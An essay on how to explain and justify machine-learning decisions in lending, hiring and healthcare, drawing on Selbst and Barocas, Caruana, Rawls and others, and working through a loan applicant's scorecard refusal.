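In the mid-1990s, researchers compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the rest as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou et al., 2015) reports that one method produced readable rules, including one that said a history of asthma lowers the risk of death. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often than others, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care and the treatment worked well. *Transparent ML* (Caruana, 2017) adds that people with asthma often seek care sooner. But a hospital that used the rule to send asthma patients home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive.

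Anyone who knows that both asthma and pneumonia affect breathing will find this rule suspicious. Working out what is wrong with it takes specialised knowledge of how hospitals treat such patients. Even with that knowledge, it is not fully clear how to correct the rule. Caruana and colleagues note that researchers could change the weight on asthma in a simple model from negative to positive, or set it to zero. Medical common sense supports a positive weight, but not a particular value.

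The verdict also depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, considers the uncorrected model good for health insurers but thinks it needs repair before anyone uses it to choose treatments. Insurers want to know what happens to patients under existing care, and under that care patients with asthma do survive more often.

Selbst and Barocas then suppose that the model had linked pneumonia risk to skin cancer instead of asthma. Doctors have no ready explanation of how skin cancer would affect a patient's chances with pneumonia, so they could not make sense of the link and would have no grounds for dismissing it as an error.

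Caruana and colleagues met a milder version of this problem when they trained a newer kind of model on data from the same research. It adds up separate contributions from each fact about a patient:

log-odds of death = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + terms for some pairs of facts

Here β₀ is a baseline. Each f can be drawn as a graph, so a doctor can inspect one relationship at a time. With a baseline of −2.2, for example, an average patient has a risk of about 10%. A fact that contributes +1, such as a very high fever, raises the risk to about 23%.

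The graph for age has small jumps at 67 and 86. Caruana and colleagues suggest that the jump at 67 may be due to retirement at around 65, which may have changed many patients' activity, insurance and willingness to see a doctor. They find the jump at 86 harder to explain. Doctors may treat patients over 85 differently, or the jump may be an artefact of the model. They propose training the model on another sample to see whether the jump persists, which would help show whether it is real even if nobody can explain it.

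### Wolves in the snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro et al., 2016) introduced LIME, a method that explains a single prediction by approximating the model with a simpler one near that case. For a photograph, it can show which parts of the picture mattered most. Ribeiro and colleagues used it on a classifier that told wolves from huskies and found that the classifier was responding to snow in the background.

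People need to know only that snow is not part of a wolf to see that this is a bad rule, but the explanation must also pick out something they can recognise. Selbst and Barocas point out that a system may construct features with no equivalent in human thought. If LIME had highlighted a texture that nobody could name or interpret, viewers could not have used their knowledge of wolves to judge the rule.

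Selbst and Barocas think the wolf and husky example is so compelling partly because people can easily explain the classifier's mistake by saying that wolves tend to live in snowy places. The classifier actually made the mistake because Ribeiro and colleagues, who wanted a bad classifier, trained it on 20 photographs selected so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. Selbst and Barocas allow that the story about where wolves live may be untrue, and admit that they disagreed about which animal was in the snow while writing their article. A story that put huskies in the snow would have convinced them just as well, since huskies pull sledges.

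So people can judge a rule correctly and still be wrong about what produced it, which matters when someone tries to repair the rule. A developer who blamed wolves' habitat might look for photographs of wolves in summer, whereas one who knew how the researchers had picked the photographs would start by replacing the whole set.

### Web browsers and staying in a job

Kim discusses a study which found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the one that came with the computer. An employer could easily turn this finding into a hiring rule. Kim thinks it is unlikely that choosing a browser makes people more dedicated. More probably, some unobserved trait leads people both to choose a browser and to stay, or the pattern may be a coincidence.

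An employer who approves of the rule has to believe something about the kind of person who installs a browser. Selbst and Barocas quote the chief analytics officer of the company involved, who suggested that such people are informed consumers who have made an active choice. This explanation sounds sensible, but it is poor evidence for the rule because the opposite finding would also have been easy to explain. If the study had found that these employees left sooner, someone could have said that people who reject the default browser are also unwilling to settle for their first job.

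Other correlations have no obvious explanation. Kim mentions one between "liking" curly fries on Facebook and higher intelligence, which she thinks is much more likely to be spurious. She may well be right, but part of the reason for thinking so is that nobody can imagine a connection. An employer who rejected the curly fries correlation and accepted the browser one for that reason would be comparing how easily each can be explained. To find out whether either correlation is real, he would have to check whether it also holds for people outside the original data.

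### Musical taste and a protected group

Grimmelmann and Westreich (2016) present their argument in *Incomprehensible Discrimination* as a court opinion from a fictional state whose citizens are animals. The police department hires officers using a model that predicts their job performance. The model uses thousands of facts about applicants, including their favourite songs by a pop singer called Gazelle. In one comparison, preferring "Try Everything" adds 1.8 points to the prediction. The developers removed species from the data, but the department has hired almost exclusively carnivores since it adopted the model.

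The opinion includes figures for four serving officers:

| Officer | Diet | Score from the model | Actual performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Herbivore | 100 | 50 |
| Bert | Carnivore | 150 | 100 |
| Charles | Herbivore | 100 | 150 |
| Denise | Carnivore | 150 | 200 |

The scores are accurate on average. The two officers who scored 100 have an average performance of 100, and the two who scored 150 have an average of 150. But the score contains no more information than the officer's diet. With a pass mark of 120, the department would hire Bert and reject Charles, who does the job better. The model may have inferred who is a carnivore from songs, addresses and other details, and then given every carnivore the carnivore average.

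To decide whether the song belongs in the model, a judge would need to know how musical taste relates to police work. Grimmelmann and Westreich imagine one acceptable explanation, in which fast music motivates officers to exercise and fitter officers catch more criminals. If nobody can provide one, they think the court should treat the model as a stand-in for species until the department shows otherwise.

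Selbst and Barocas object that the model might be picking up some other trait that nobody has thought of and that affects both musical taste and performance. They are right that lacking a story does not prove the model is tracking species. But people can test this suspicion without a story. If the score also predicts which carnivores will perform better than others, it must contain some information besides species. The score in the table does not predict this, because Bert and Denise have the same score and very different results.

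### Two default rules for strange relationships

An organisation has to decide whether to use a relationship that is accurate but that nobody can make sense of. Selbst and Barocas find two defaults in these examples. The computer scientists remove relationships that are plainly wrong and keep the rest. The legal scholars would exclude relationships unless someone can explain them. US guidance on fair lending takes the same approach, recommending a "nexus" between each factor and creditworthiness.

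The argument for keeping strange relationships is that finding them is much of the reason for using machine learning. If skin cancer does indicate a higher risk from pneumonia, a hospital that ignores the link will send home some patients who should have stayed. Requiring an intuitive story also favours what people already believe, including their prejudices. Kim accepts that traditional hiring, which relies on intuition, may contain considerable bias. In the animals' police department, managers used to deny promotion to herbivores because prey animals were supposedly too meek to lead. A rule based on that story would have passed a test that required only an intuitive explanation.

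The case for excluding rules that an employer can't explain is strongest when they harm a group that the law protects. Grimmelmann and Westreich would ask the employer for an explanation only if an algorithm produced the rule and the rule puts such a group at a disadvantage. Kim would likewise require a justification only for models with disproportionate effects on protected groups. The employer, not the rejected applicant, chose the model and has the data. If the applicant had to show what was wrong with the model, the employer would gain from not understanding it. An employer that has to explain the model has a reason to study it and may then improve it. It might discover that musical taste is only a sign of motivation and decide to measure motivation directly.

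The legal scholars require more than a story about the relationship, although Selbst and Barocas describe them as asking whether people can tell one. Grimmelmann and Westreich give "empirically validated evidence" as an example of what would support the claim about fast music. Kim wants the employer to show that the model is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful", which includes showing that errors in the data have not distorted it. A manager who could say only that herbivores seem meek would fail both tests.

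The choice between the defaults can be put as a simple calculation. Let p be the probability that a strange relationship will hold up when the organisation acts on it, B the benefit of using it if it does, and H the harm of using it if it doesn't. Using it is worthwhile on balance if:

p × B > (1 − p) × H

If p is 0.9 and the harm is five times the benefit, the organisation should use the relationship, because 0.9 is more than 0.1 × 5 = 0.5. If the harm is twenty times the benefit, it should not, because 0.9 is less than 0.1 × 20 = 2. Intuition is little help in estimating p for a relationship that makes no sense to anyone, which is why the default matters so much. The calculation also leaves out who gains and who loses. In the hospital, the same patients may benefit from a sound rule and suffer from an unsound one. In hiring, the employer gets most of the benefit and the applicants suffer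 most of the harm, which is a reason to be stricter.

The developers of the pneumonia models did not always follow the permissive default. In the 1990s, neural networks gave the most accurate predictions, but the researchers chose a simpler model for use on patients. They knew how to correct the asthma problem, but they worried that the networks might contain other dangerous patterns that nobody could see, such as a lower predicted risk for pregnant women, who may also have received unusually aggressive treatment.

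### What intuition does well

People know a great deal about the world that a model's data leave out, so they can spot mistakes that ordinary accuracy tests miss. Ribeiro and colleagues compared two classifiers that sorted online posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. One scored 94% on the standard test and the other 88.6%. But the higher-scoring classifier relied on clues such as authors' names, and on a new collection of websites it was right only 57.3% of the time, compared with 69% for the other. People with no training in machine learning could usually pick the better classifier once they saw which words each one used.

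Experts can notice subtler problems. In the newer pneumonia model, the predicted risk was high for very slow and very fast heart rates but did not seem to vary between 40 and 120. This looked odd to Caruana and colleagues, who checked the records and found no patients with a rate in that range. The hospitals had apparently entered 0 for everyone whose heart rate they considered normal. The model also predicted lower risk for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that this was again because of early or aggressive care.

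Intuition can only catch problems that an explanation reveals. Nobody had noticed the chest pain pattern in the 1990s. AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk, explains that the rule-based system had found no rule about chest pain. The neural network had probably learned the pattern, but nobody could read it there.

Selbst and Barocas also value intuition because it lets people think of rival explanations and argue about them. For example, someone who suspects that early treatment protects patients with chest pain can test that explanation by comparing those who arrived early with those who arrived late.

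### How intuition fails

People often accept an intuitive explanation without testing whether the rule is justified. Selbst and Barocas warn of "just so" stories, which make good sense of the facts but are unreliable. They connect these stories to what psychologists call the narrative fallacy, the tendency to trust an account because it is coherent. A coherent story that matches what people already believe can lead an organisation to accept a false pattern.

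One of Kim's hypothetical examples shows how easily this could happen. Suppose an employer's data suggest that people who have served in the military perform worse at work. A manager might explain this by saying that soldiers get used to following orders and lack initiative. But if these employees also have less education than the others, military service may be associated with better performance once a researcher controls for education. The manager could explain that too, by pointing to soldiers' discipline.

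Intuition can also make people reject true findings. Selbst and Barocas cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who reports studies in which people who could see a formula's prediction still did worse than the formula, because they overruled it based on what they thought they knew about the case. A doctor who crossed out every unfamiliar factor in a medical model might make the same mistake, probably thinking she was being careful.

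Even a good explanation of a pattern may not show that using it is fair. According to Kim, a company called Evolv found that employees who lived closer to work stayed in their jobs longer. This is easy to explain, since long commutes are tiring. Evolv nevertheless left distance out of its hiring algorithm, because where people live is correlated with race. To see the problem, Evolv had to know about housing patterns, which have nothing to do with why commuting makes people leave. Someone satisfied with the explanation about tiring commutes could easily have missed it.

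### Why causal rules may still be nonintuitive

Critics of machine learning often complain that it relies on mere correlation, and some conclude that rules should rest on causes. Selbst and Barocas think the real objection is to correlations that do not fit a familiar causal story, whether or not the story is true. Few people would object to a lender that counts missed payments against applicants, although a missed payment may be only a symptom of the money troubles that lead to default.

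Causal rules can be just as nonintuitive because, as Selbst and Barocas note, mood, sleep, food and rational choice may all play a part in a single action. An experiment might show that an extra hour of sleep makes people more likely to pay their bills if they have eaten breakfast and less likely if they haven't. A lender that used this finding would be relying on a real cause, but its applicants would be as baffled as if it had used their favourite songs.

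Researchers who look for causes also depend on intuition at the start, because almost any earlier event could have contributed to a later one and they have to limit the causes they consider. The causes they find may leave much of the outcome unexplained, because some of it is due to chance.

Causal knowledge is still valuable. In the asthma case, the hospital needed to know that treatment was lowering the death rate, because a decision based on the model could have taken that treatment away. But knowing the cause does not settle whether a rule is fair. It is easy to understand how serious illness can cause people to default on loans, yet many people would still object to a lender that refused applicants because they were ill.

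### Whether plain explanations are enough

*Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, by the philosopher Zerilli, expresses more confidence in explanations that people find natural. Zerilli points out that officials usually explain their decisions in terms of beliefs and desires. A judge might say she gave a lenient sentence because she believed the offender was sorry and she wanted to rehabilitate him. Following the philosopher Daniel Dennett, Zerilli argues that people can understand complex machines in a similar way. They can predict a chess computer's moves by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, without knowing how its program works.

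He thinks an explanation of roughly this form is often enough to judge whether an automated decision is justified, provided it lets people track the system's behaviour. The explanation need not be complete or match the system's actual calculations. He considers the inner workings of human beings as hard to understand as those of the most complex neural networks, yet people judge one another's decisions all the time.

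This is a good reply to anyone who thinks only a full technical account could justify a decision. It is less effective against Selbst and Barocas, who doubt that even an accurate, readable account is always enough. When a judge says she was moved by remorse, listeners already have views about whether remorse should count. If a hospital says its system aims to predict deaths and treats skin cancer as relevant, the explanation has the form Zerilli wants and may let people predict the system's behaviour perfectly, but patients and doctors still can't tell whether skin cancer should count. For rules like this, Selbst and Barocas would look to records of how people developed the model and why they made their choices.

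## Justifying the system as a whole

When nobody can make sense of a relationship in a rule, people can still ask whether the organisation was right to adopt the rule. Ana could ask this about her lender's scorecard even if she accepted that 55 points was the correct total. Her question would concern everyone the scorecard covers, so the lender would not answer it by showing that refusing her was right.

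### Practices and the acts that fall under them

In *Two Concepts of Rules*, the political philosopher John Rawls (1955) distinguishes justifying a practice from justifying a particular action that falls under it. A judge can justify imprisoning a bank robber by citing the robbery and the law against it, but a legislator who defends having prisons must explain what good they do. Allan (2020) explains in *John Rawls* that Rawls used the distinction to defend utilitarianism, which judges conduct by the good it produces, against the objection that it would permit unjust punishment and the breaking of promises. A utilitarian can evaluate the practice of imprisonment by its consequences and still expect the judge to follow the law.

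A clerk who refuses Ana is in the judge's position. He can cite her score of 55 and the pass mark of 70, but that is a good answer only if the lender has a good reason for using the scorecard.

Rawls's "Two Concepts of Rules" distinguishes two ways of thinking about rules. On one view, a rule sums up what has usually worked best in past cases, and people may set it aside when a case does not fit. On the other, rules define a practice, and nobody taking part can reopen them case by case. A baseball batter, for example, cannot ask for a fourth strike on the ground that it would be best on the whole. A scorecard fitted to old loans begins as a summary of past cases, but lenders often apply it as strictly as the rules of a game. So even a good defence of the scorecard may leave Ana with a reasonable question about her own case.

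Writers on automated decisions make similar distinctions, but they are classifying explanations, whereas Rawls was writing about justifications. Sandra Wachter and colleagues separate explanations of how a system functions from explanations of a specific decision. Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale call an explanation model-centric if it describes the model and subject-centric if it starts from a particular person's case. Selbst and Barocas contrast logic-based explanations, which describe the reasoning behind decisions, with outcome-based ones, which give only the facts that mattered to one result.

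### The choices behind a scorecard

Somebody has to decide what a scorecard is for. In an example from Selbst and Barocas, one lender wants to minimise defaults, another to maximise profit, and a third to lend to people whom other lenders overlook. The aim affects the target, which is the outcome the model predicts. A lender that wants to avoid defaults would predict each applicant's probability of default, while a lender that wants profit would predict how much it would earn from each applicant.

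Suppose that two people each ask to borrow 1,000 dollars, and that the lender loses 600 dollars whenever such a borrower defaults. If d is the probability of default, then:

expected profit = (1 − d) × interest − d × 600

Ben would pay 40 dollars in interest and has a 2% chance of defaulting, so the lender's expected profit is 0.98 × 40 − 0.02 × 600 = 27.20 dollars. Carla would pay 200 dollars and has a 10% chance of defaulting, so the expected profit is 0.9 × 200 − 0.1 × 600 = 120 dollars. A lender that ranks applicants by risk puts Ben first, and one that ranks them by expected profit puts Carla first. Neither ranking contains an error, and nobody could decide between them by inspecting the models.

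The pass mark also depends on the aim. A loan on Carla's terms makes money on average if the borrower's chance of repaying is above 600 ÷ (600 + 200), or 75%. If the lender insists on 90%, it turns away loans it expects to be profitable. It may have a good reason, such as not wanting to burden people with debts they cannot repay, but it has to give it.

A target may also be a poor proxy for what the organisation cares about. Hospitals in the United States used an algorithm to choose patients for a programme of extra care. It predicted how much patients would cost, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues showed in 2019 that it underestimated the needs of Black patients, because the health system had been spending less on them than on equally sick white patients. For example, two equally ill patients might cost 8,000 and 5,000 dollars next year because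 the second finds it harder to get treatment. If the programme admits everyone above 6,000 dollars, it will exclude the second patient even if its predictions of spending are perfect. Checking the predictions against actual spending would not reveal this problem, so the hospitals needed to justify treating spending as a measure of need.

A justification should also cover the options the organisation rejected. Selbst and Barocas describe how lenders used to work with borrowers throughout a loan to make sure they repaid, and how banks adopted credit scores to save money. A lender could go back to the old method, but it would probably have to charge higher interest and might lose customers to its competitors. Other constraints include the price of data, the shortage of people who understand both lending and modelling, and respect for applicants' privacy. Traditional credit scorers tend not to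 pay for the extra data needed to make predictions about people on the margins of society. Their models therefore reflect a judgement that including these people is not worth the money.

Finally, the organisation has to say what it does with the score, because two lenders could use the same model and treat the same applicant very differently. One might automatically reject everyone whose predicted chance of default is over 50%. The other, a credit union that knows its members, might have loan officers review everyone between 40% and 60%.

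Sometimes the use of a model changes after people have accepted it. Chicago's police had a list of the 400 people thought most likely to be involved in violent crime. According to Selbst and Barocas, the city sought money for the list by saying it would offer these people more social services, but then only put them under surveillance. Even a good argument for the original plan would not have justified the surveillance. Selbst and Barocas also imagine a lender that uses accurate predictions of default to find people in neglected communities who will accept unfairly high interest rates. We can tell that this is predatory without looking at the model.

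### Putting the choices on record

Nobody can work out most of these choices by inspecting a finished model, so Selbst and Barocas want developers to document them. Developers could do this in an algorithmic impact statement, based on the environmental impact statements that US federal law has required since 1970. The developer would describe the target, the data and the facts it considered using. It would also describe the options it rejected, its reasons, and the likely effects of each option, including doing nothing. The public could comment on a draft before the developer published the final version.

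Such a record can help justify a rule that makes no intuitive sense. Selbst and Barocas imagine a credit score that uses facts from social media. The facts predict default reliably, but nobody can say why, and the score puts Black applicants at a disadvantage. If someone asks the lead engineer why social media should matter, she can only point to the correlation. The record might contain a better answer. Perhaps her team built the model with and without these facts and found that including them made the racial gap smaller. Or perhaps the team found more sensible facts that would have worked as well but were extremely expensive to collect.

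If the social media data really narrowed the gap, banning them because they seem strange would hurt the people the ban was supposed to protect. Lower cost is a weaker reason for using them, since the lender saves the money and the applicants bear the disadvantage. Selbst and Barocas think that both reasons should be considered but that neither is automatically enough, and they accept that some rules will remain hard to judge even with full documentation. A developer could also carefully document a project that it should never have started, so the record has to include the project's aim and the option of doing nothing, and someone other than the developer has to read it.

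Publishing the rule itself is different because people can then apply it themselves. For example, SCHUFA has published the points behind its new German credit score, so anyone who knows what SCHUFA has on file about them can compute their score.

But to judge the system, consumers would need to know more than how to compute their scores. The table of points does not include the evidence for each figure or a comparison with alternatives, such as a score that ignores addresses. SCHUFA also does not make the loans. Each bank sets its own minimum score and decides what else to consider, so a consumer can calculate her score exactly and still not know whether a bank will lend to her or why it chose that minimum.

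### Who can demand the justification

Design publicity is the view that organisations owe the public enough information to debate a system's design. They must state their goal, how they made that goal measurable, and how well the system performed in tests. They must also prove that they apply the same rule to everyone.

Suppose a stadium wants to use face recognition to keep out terrorists. If its owners consider letting in a terrorist and turning away an innocent fan equally bad, they would want the system that makes the fewest mistakes overall. With five of 50,000 visitors on the watch list, a system that never stops anyone would be right 99.99% of the time. Security experts would object, and they could do so because the owners had disclosed how they weighed the two mistakes. Others might object to the test photographs or to the way the police compiled the watch list. Design publicity requires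 the owners to give these critics something definite to criticise, but not to convince them.

Supporters of design publicity also use it to defend individual decisions. They argue that if a system is justified and the organisation applies it consistently, its decisions are justified too, including the unavoidable mistakes. They compare this to Rawls's later idea that whatever results from just institutions is just. If a hospital distributes a scarce treatment by lottery, the losers have no complaint unless the hospital makes an exception for the head physician's son. The argument depends heavily on the mistakes being unavoidable. If an organisation could have prevented a mistake by asking one more question, the fact that it asked everyone the same questions does not excuse the mistake.

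Gillis and Simons (2019), in *Explanation < Justification*, doubt that giving people information achieves much by itself. They want accountability, which they define as a relationship between two parties. A company is accountable to someone if it has to justify its conduct to them and may be penalized if they find the justification inadequate. A king who fears a rebellion may govern more carefully, but he is not accountable to his subjects, because he does not have to justify his conduct to them.

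To show how an explanation can miss the point, Gillis and Simons imagine a driver who is paralysed after a wheel comes off her car. She asks why she crashed and receives a report on the forces acting on the wheel and the molecules in the car's body. The report may be correct, but she wants to know why the wheel came off when the manufacturer had serviced the car a month earlier. They think explanations of machine learning models often fail in the same way. For example, Facebook could build a tool that lets a user change his sex, home state or interest in cats and see how his news feed changes. He would learn what affects his feed but not why Facebook ranks posts by how much people engage with them. The company might welcome the tool as a distraction from that question.

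Gillis and Simons therefore want companies to justify their design choices to well-resourced regulators. A regulator would ask about the company's goals and policies, what its model predicts, where the data came from, which facts the company included or left out, and how staff and software interact. The company would have to give reasons for all its answers. The EU's data protection law already provides a suitable instrument, the data protection impact assessment, which organisations must carry out before high-risk uses of personal data.

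Lazar starts from power instead. He argues that even when people use power for good ends, they must use it in the right way and have the right to use it. In a democracy, that right comes from the political community, which must be able to find out whether the powerful are keeping to its terms. He calls this the publicity requirement. In one example, a town uses a computer to appoint 1,000 litter constables at random, notifies them privately and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger orders you to pick up some litter. Even if he is a constable, he can't prove it, and Lazar doubts that the order gives you any reason to obey.

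On this view, institutions owe explanations mainly to the whole community and only partly to the individuals they decide about. They do not have to explain every decision, as long as they can provide explanations on request, and they can meet the requirement by showing that the decision system is legitimate. The explanations must be good enough for a reasonably competent citizen to tell whether it is. Lazar also argues that a justification without an explanation would not be enough. A benefits office might show that all its decisions were good, but citizens would still not know how it had reached them or whether it had the authority to make them.

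The publicity requirement demands a lot of a government but gives Ana much less against a private lender. Lazar distinguishes between power exercised in the public's name, on the public's behalf, and merely with the public's permission. Companies in a market usually have the last kind. They must be able to show that they are allowed to do what they do, but the stricter procedural standards may not apply to them. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* offers a simpler reason why a private lender owes a justification. People would not tolerate lenders or employers who decided by flipping a coin, even if applicants could try elsewhere, because that would show no respect for how much applicants have at stake. This reason applies whether or not the lender resembles a government, but it does not determine how detailed the justification must be.

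Pamuk, in *Beyond Transparency*, agrees with Lazar that the public is the right audience but thinks he asks the wrong thing of governments. She proposes a "system-level justification" that ordinary citizens can follow. She lists five things a government could justify: the result in a single case, the decision rule, the choice of what to optimise, how developers trained and tested the system, and its effects on society. Most technical explanations concern the single case and the rule. Pamuk would concentrate on the other three, because citizens can understand them even when the rule is nonintuitive.

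One of Pamuk's examples is a US policy, announced in March 2025, of using AI to search foreign students' social media for signs of support for terrorist groups and revoking the visas of those flagged. A technical explanation might list the phrases that counted most heavily. Readers might suspect bias if the list included verses from the Quran, but they could not be sure what it meant. She thinks they would learn more from hearing how the developers defined support for terrorism, whose posts they used as examples, and how many wrongly revoked visas the government would accept to catch one real sympathiser.

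Pamuk criticises Lazar for relying on what the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron calls forensic accountability, which measures conduct against existing rules. A new algorithm can create winners and losers whom those rules don't cover, so she thinks citizens must be free to judge it by their own standards. This is somewhat unfair to Lazar, who says that power also needs a substantive justification and wants the value judgements in a system's design on the public record so that people can object to them. But Pamuk is right that checking a system for legality and proper authorisation can leave its worst features unexamined.

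### Whether a regulator's approval is enough

If a regulator has examined the scorecard and approved it, the lender might say it owes Ana no further defence. Gillis and Simons give several reasons for trusting regulators more than individuals to examine such systems. People often misunderstand even simple disclosures, and few have the time to act on them. Discrimination usually becomes visible only when someone compares many decisions, but a refused applicant sees only her own. A regulator can also take on cases that matter a great deal to society but are not worth any one person's trouble.

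Regulators can also examine information that is kept from the public. Lazar accepts that some rules would be useless if published, because people would game them, and that an army cannot explain its use of AI to its enemies. In such cases, he thinks institutions can explain themselves in private to the public's representatives. The public can still replace those representatives if they do the job badly.

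The same is not true of most regulators. Gillis and Simons concede that central banks and environmental agencies hold others to account without being democratic themselves. They set this aside as a separate problem, but it bears directly on whether a regulator's approval can replace a justification to the people affected. European impact assessments are usually private. Selbst and Barocas report that officials encourage organisations to publish summaries, but that the law otherwise relies on organisations to consult the data protection authority when the risk is high. An applicant may know that somebody approved the system but not what standard they used.

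Pamuk describes a case in which official approval did little to settle whether a system was justified. When the pandemic forced the UK government to cancel A-levels, the exams that English pupils take before university, the exam regulator developed an algorithm to assign grades. It used each school's past results and its teachers' ranking of their pupils. Almost 40% of pupils received lower grades than they had expected, and good pupils at large state schools lost the most. Pamuk argues that the algorithm was properly authorised, followed clear rules and broke no discrimination law. The government explained that it had wanted to prevent grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Once people understood this, they could see why a strong pupil at a school with weak past results had done badly. People protested, and the head of the regulator and the most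 senior civil servant in the education department resigned.

This regulator was judging its own work, and an independent one might have noticed the problem before any pupil received a grade, so the case does not show that regulators are useless. It does show that the dispute was about more than competence. The regulator had decided that stable grades mattered more than giving each pupil a chance to do better than her school's record, and many people who understood that decision rejected it. An expert can tell the public how many pupils will lose out under each option, but she has no special authority to say which loss is acceptable.

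Openness to experts has similar limits. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses an algorithm to help decide which reports of child neglect or abuse to investigate. Pamuk praises the county for publishing its methods and much of its data and for inviting outside evaluations. Researchers who used this material disagreed about whether the tool was racially biased. But she says officials never explained their goals and trade-offs in a forum that would reach the families most affected.

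It would probably be most sensible for regulators to verify claims that applicants cannot check, such as the lender's error rates. The lender would still have to tell applicants its aim, its main trade-offs and what the regulator checked. Ana would have to trust the regulator about the figures, but she could judge for herself whether they justified the rule.

### Equally accurate rules that refuse different people

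All these accounts assume that an organisation can give reasons for its choice of rule, but it may have found several that work equally well. Suppose Ana's lender tests two rules on the records of 1,000 people and each gives the right answer for 900 of them:

| | Rule B right | Rule B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Rule A right | 860 | 40 |
| Rule A wrong | 40 | 60 |

Eighty people would get a loan under one rule but not the other. In general, if each rule makes e mistakes and they share s of them, the rules disagree about 2 × (e − s) people. The lender can say that either rule is better than guessing or its old method. That justifies using one of them, but it gives the people whom only Rule A turns down no reason why the lender chose Rule A.

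Lazar thinks explanations should show whether engineers chose arbitrarily among models that performed about equally well but had very different effects on particular people. He wants decisions to be robust, so that people do not get the right result merely by luck. He does not say how the engineers should choose.

The tie will often disappear once the lender considers more than accuracy. One rule may be easier to understand or check for errors, or may put less of the burden on people who are already badly off. Discrimination law also sometimes gives a lender reason to look for a less discriminatory alternative. Pamuk's emphasis on social effects helps here, because two rules that make the same number of mistakes can distribute them very differently. A lender that stopped looking once it found an accurate rule cannot say whether a better one was available, which is another reason to record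 the options it considered.

The lender could also treat the 80 people differently from everyone else. Suppose half of them would repay. If the lender approved all 80, it would be right about 40 and wrong about 40, so it would still make 900 correct decisions out of 1,000. On the terms of Carla's loan, however, it would earn $8,000 (40 × $200) from those who repaid and lose $24,000 (40 × $600) on those who defaulted. That is a reason not to approve all 80, and people can weigh it against the interests of the 40 who would have repaid. The lender could instead ask a loan officer to review these cases, as the imaginary credit union does with its borderline applicants. The review is worthwhile only if the officer can find something the two rules missed.

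If a tie remains after all this, the lender may have to pick a rule at random. This is easier to defend than flipping a coin instead of assessing applicants, because the lender has already used every good reason it could find. It could choose once and apply the same rule to everyone, which would satisfy design publicity's demand for consistency. But if other lenders adopted that rule too, the same people would be turned down everywhere. Creel and Hellman's proposal to choose at random for each applicant would avoid this, but it would sometimes treat two identical applicants differently. Choosing once seems better for a single public agency, and choosing for each applicant seems better for an industry in which many firms would otherwise share a model.

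Under either approach, the lender will refuse some people whom an equally good rule would have accepted. If Ana is one of them, the lender can defend using a rule of this quality, but it cannot truthfully tell her that accuracy required it to turn her down.

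## Justifying one person's decision

A lender that can defend its scorecard well must still tell Ana something about her own refusal. An individual-level justification would give reasons why her result is right. Lenders and researchers have several standard ways of explaining a single result, but most don't give such reasons.

### Reason codes

A reason code is a short reason for an adverse decision, such as "debt too high for income". US lenders have to send something like this to the people they turn down. The simplest way to choose the codes is to count the points an applicant lost on each factor. Ana lost 20 of the 30 points for debt and 15 of the 20 for her address, so her letter would list debt first.

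The order depends on whom the lender compares Ana with. By counting lost points, the lender compares her with a perfect applicant. Suppose it compares her with the average applicant instead, and 20% of applicants meet the debt criterion and 80% meet the address criterion. The average applicant then gets 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 points for debt and 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 for address. Ana is 4 points below average on debt and 12 below on address, so her letter would list the address first, though a letter based on either comparison would be accurate.

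In more complex models the facts interact, so there are no separate points to count. SHAP, a popular tool, borrows a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) illustrates the method with a shared taxi that costs 20 dollars. Alice has a better passenger rating than Bob. If she orders the taxi, her ride costs 10 dollars and adding Bob costs another 10. If Bob orders it, his ride costs 15 dollars and adding Alice costs 5. Averaging the two cases, Alice pays 7.50 dollars and Bob pays 12.50.

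The same method can divide the responsibility for Ana's refusal between her debt and her address. Changing either one first is enough for her to pass, and changing the other as well adds nothing. Each therefore gets half the responsibility, although she lost more points for her debt.

Babic and colleagues call explanations from SHAP and LIME rationalisations. LIME's simple model approximates the original model only for cases close to the applicant's. If Steve and Stacey apply to the same lender, the weights LIME gives for Steve's decision may be wrong for Stacey's.

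A reason code can also refer the applicant to something equally unexplained. *Explainable AI as evidence of fair decisions* (Leben, 2023) retells a newspaper story about Joseph, a Californian whom Bank of America refused a credit card despite his excellent credit score of 820. The bank's letter cited a different score, which the company SageStream had produced with a neural network from data that included phone bills and payday loans. Joseph contacted SageStream but could not get a satisfactory explanation of how it had calculated the score.

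Even with a perfect set of reason codes, Ana would learn only which facts counted against her and in what order. She would still have no reason to think those facts should count, or that they should outweigh a clean payment record.

### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change that would have reversed the decision. With debt below 35% of her income, Ana would have scored 40 + 30 + 5 = 75. With three years at her address, she would have scored 40 + 10 + 20 = 70, exactly the pass mark. Either change would have been enough, so a lender that mentions only one gives her a true but partial account.

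Counterfactuals show people how big a change they need, which a ranking of factors often does not. If Ana earns 30,000 dollars a year, her debt of 40% of her income is 12,000 dollars. To bring it below 10,500 dollars, she has to pay off slightly more than 1,500 dollars. Meeting the address criterion would take her two more years.

This advice assumes that she can change one fact without changing the others. Computer scientists who work on such advice object that facts about people affect one another. Staying put for two years might mean turning down a better-paid job in another town, and her debt might then grow relative to her income.

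Ana now knows that 1,500 dollars made the difference between a loan and a refusal, but she does not know why the cutoff is 35%, or whether someone just above it is a worse risk than someone just below.

### Four versions of Ana's refusal

A justification of the rule and a justification of the result can come apart. In each of these four cases Ana scores 55 and the lender turns her down:

| Case | What the lender owes her |
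|---|---|
| The rule is sound and the facts are correct | The facts it used, the sum, and its defence of the rule |
| The rule is sound, but her address record is wrong | A corrected record and a new decision |
| The rule is sound, but her employer made her move | An exception, or a reason for not making one |
| The rule is unsound, and the lender applied it without error | An admission that its reason was bad, and a decision under a better rule |

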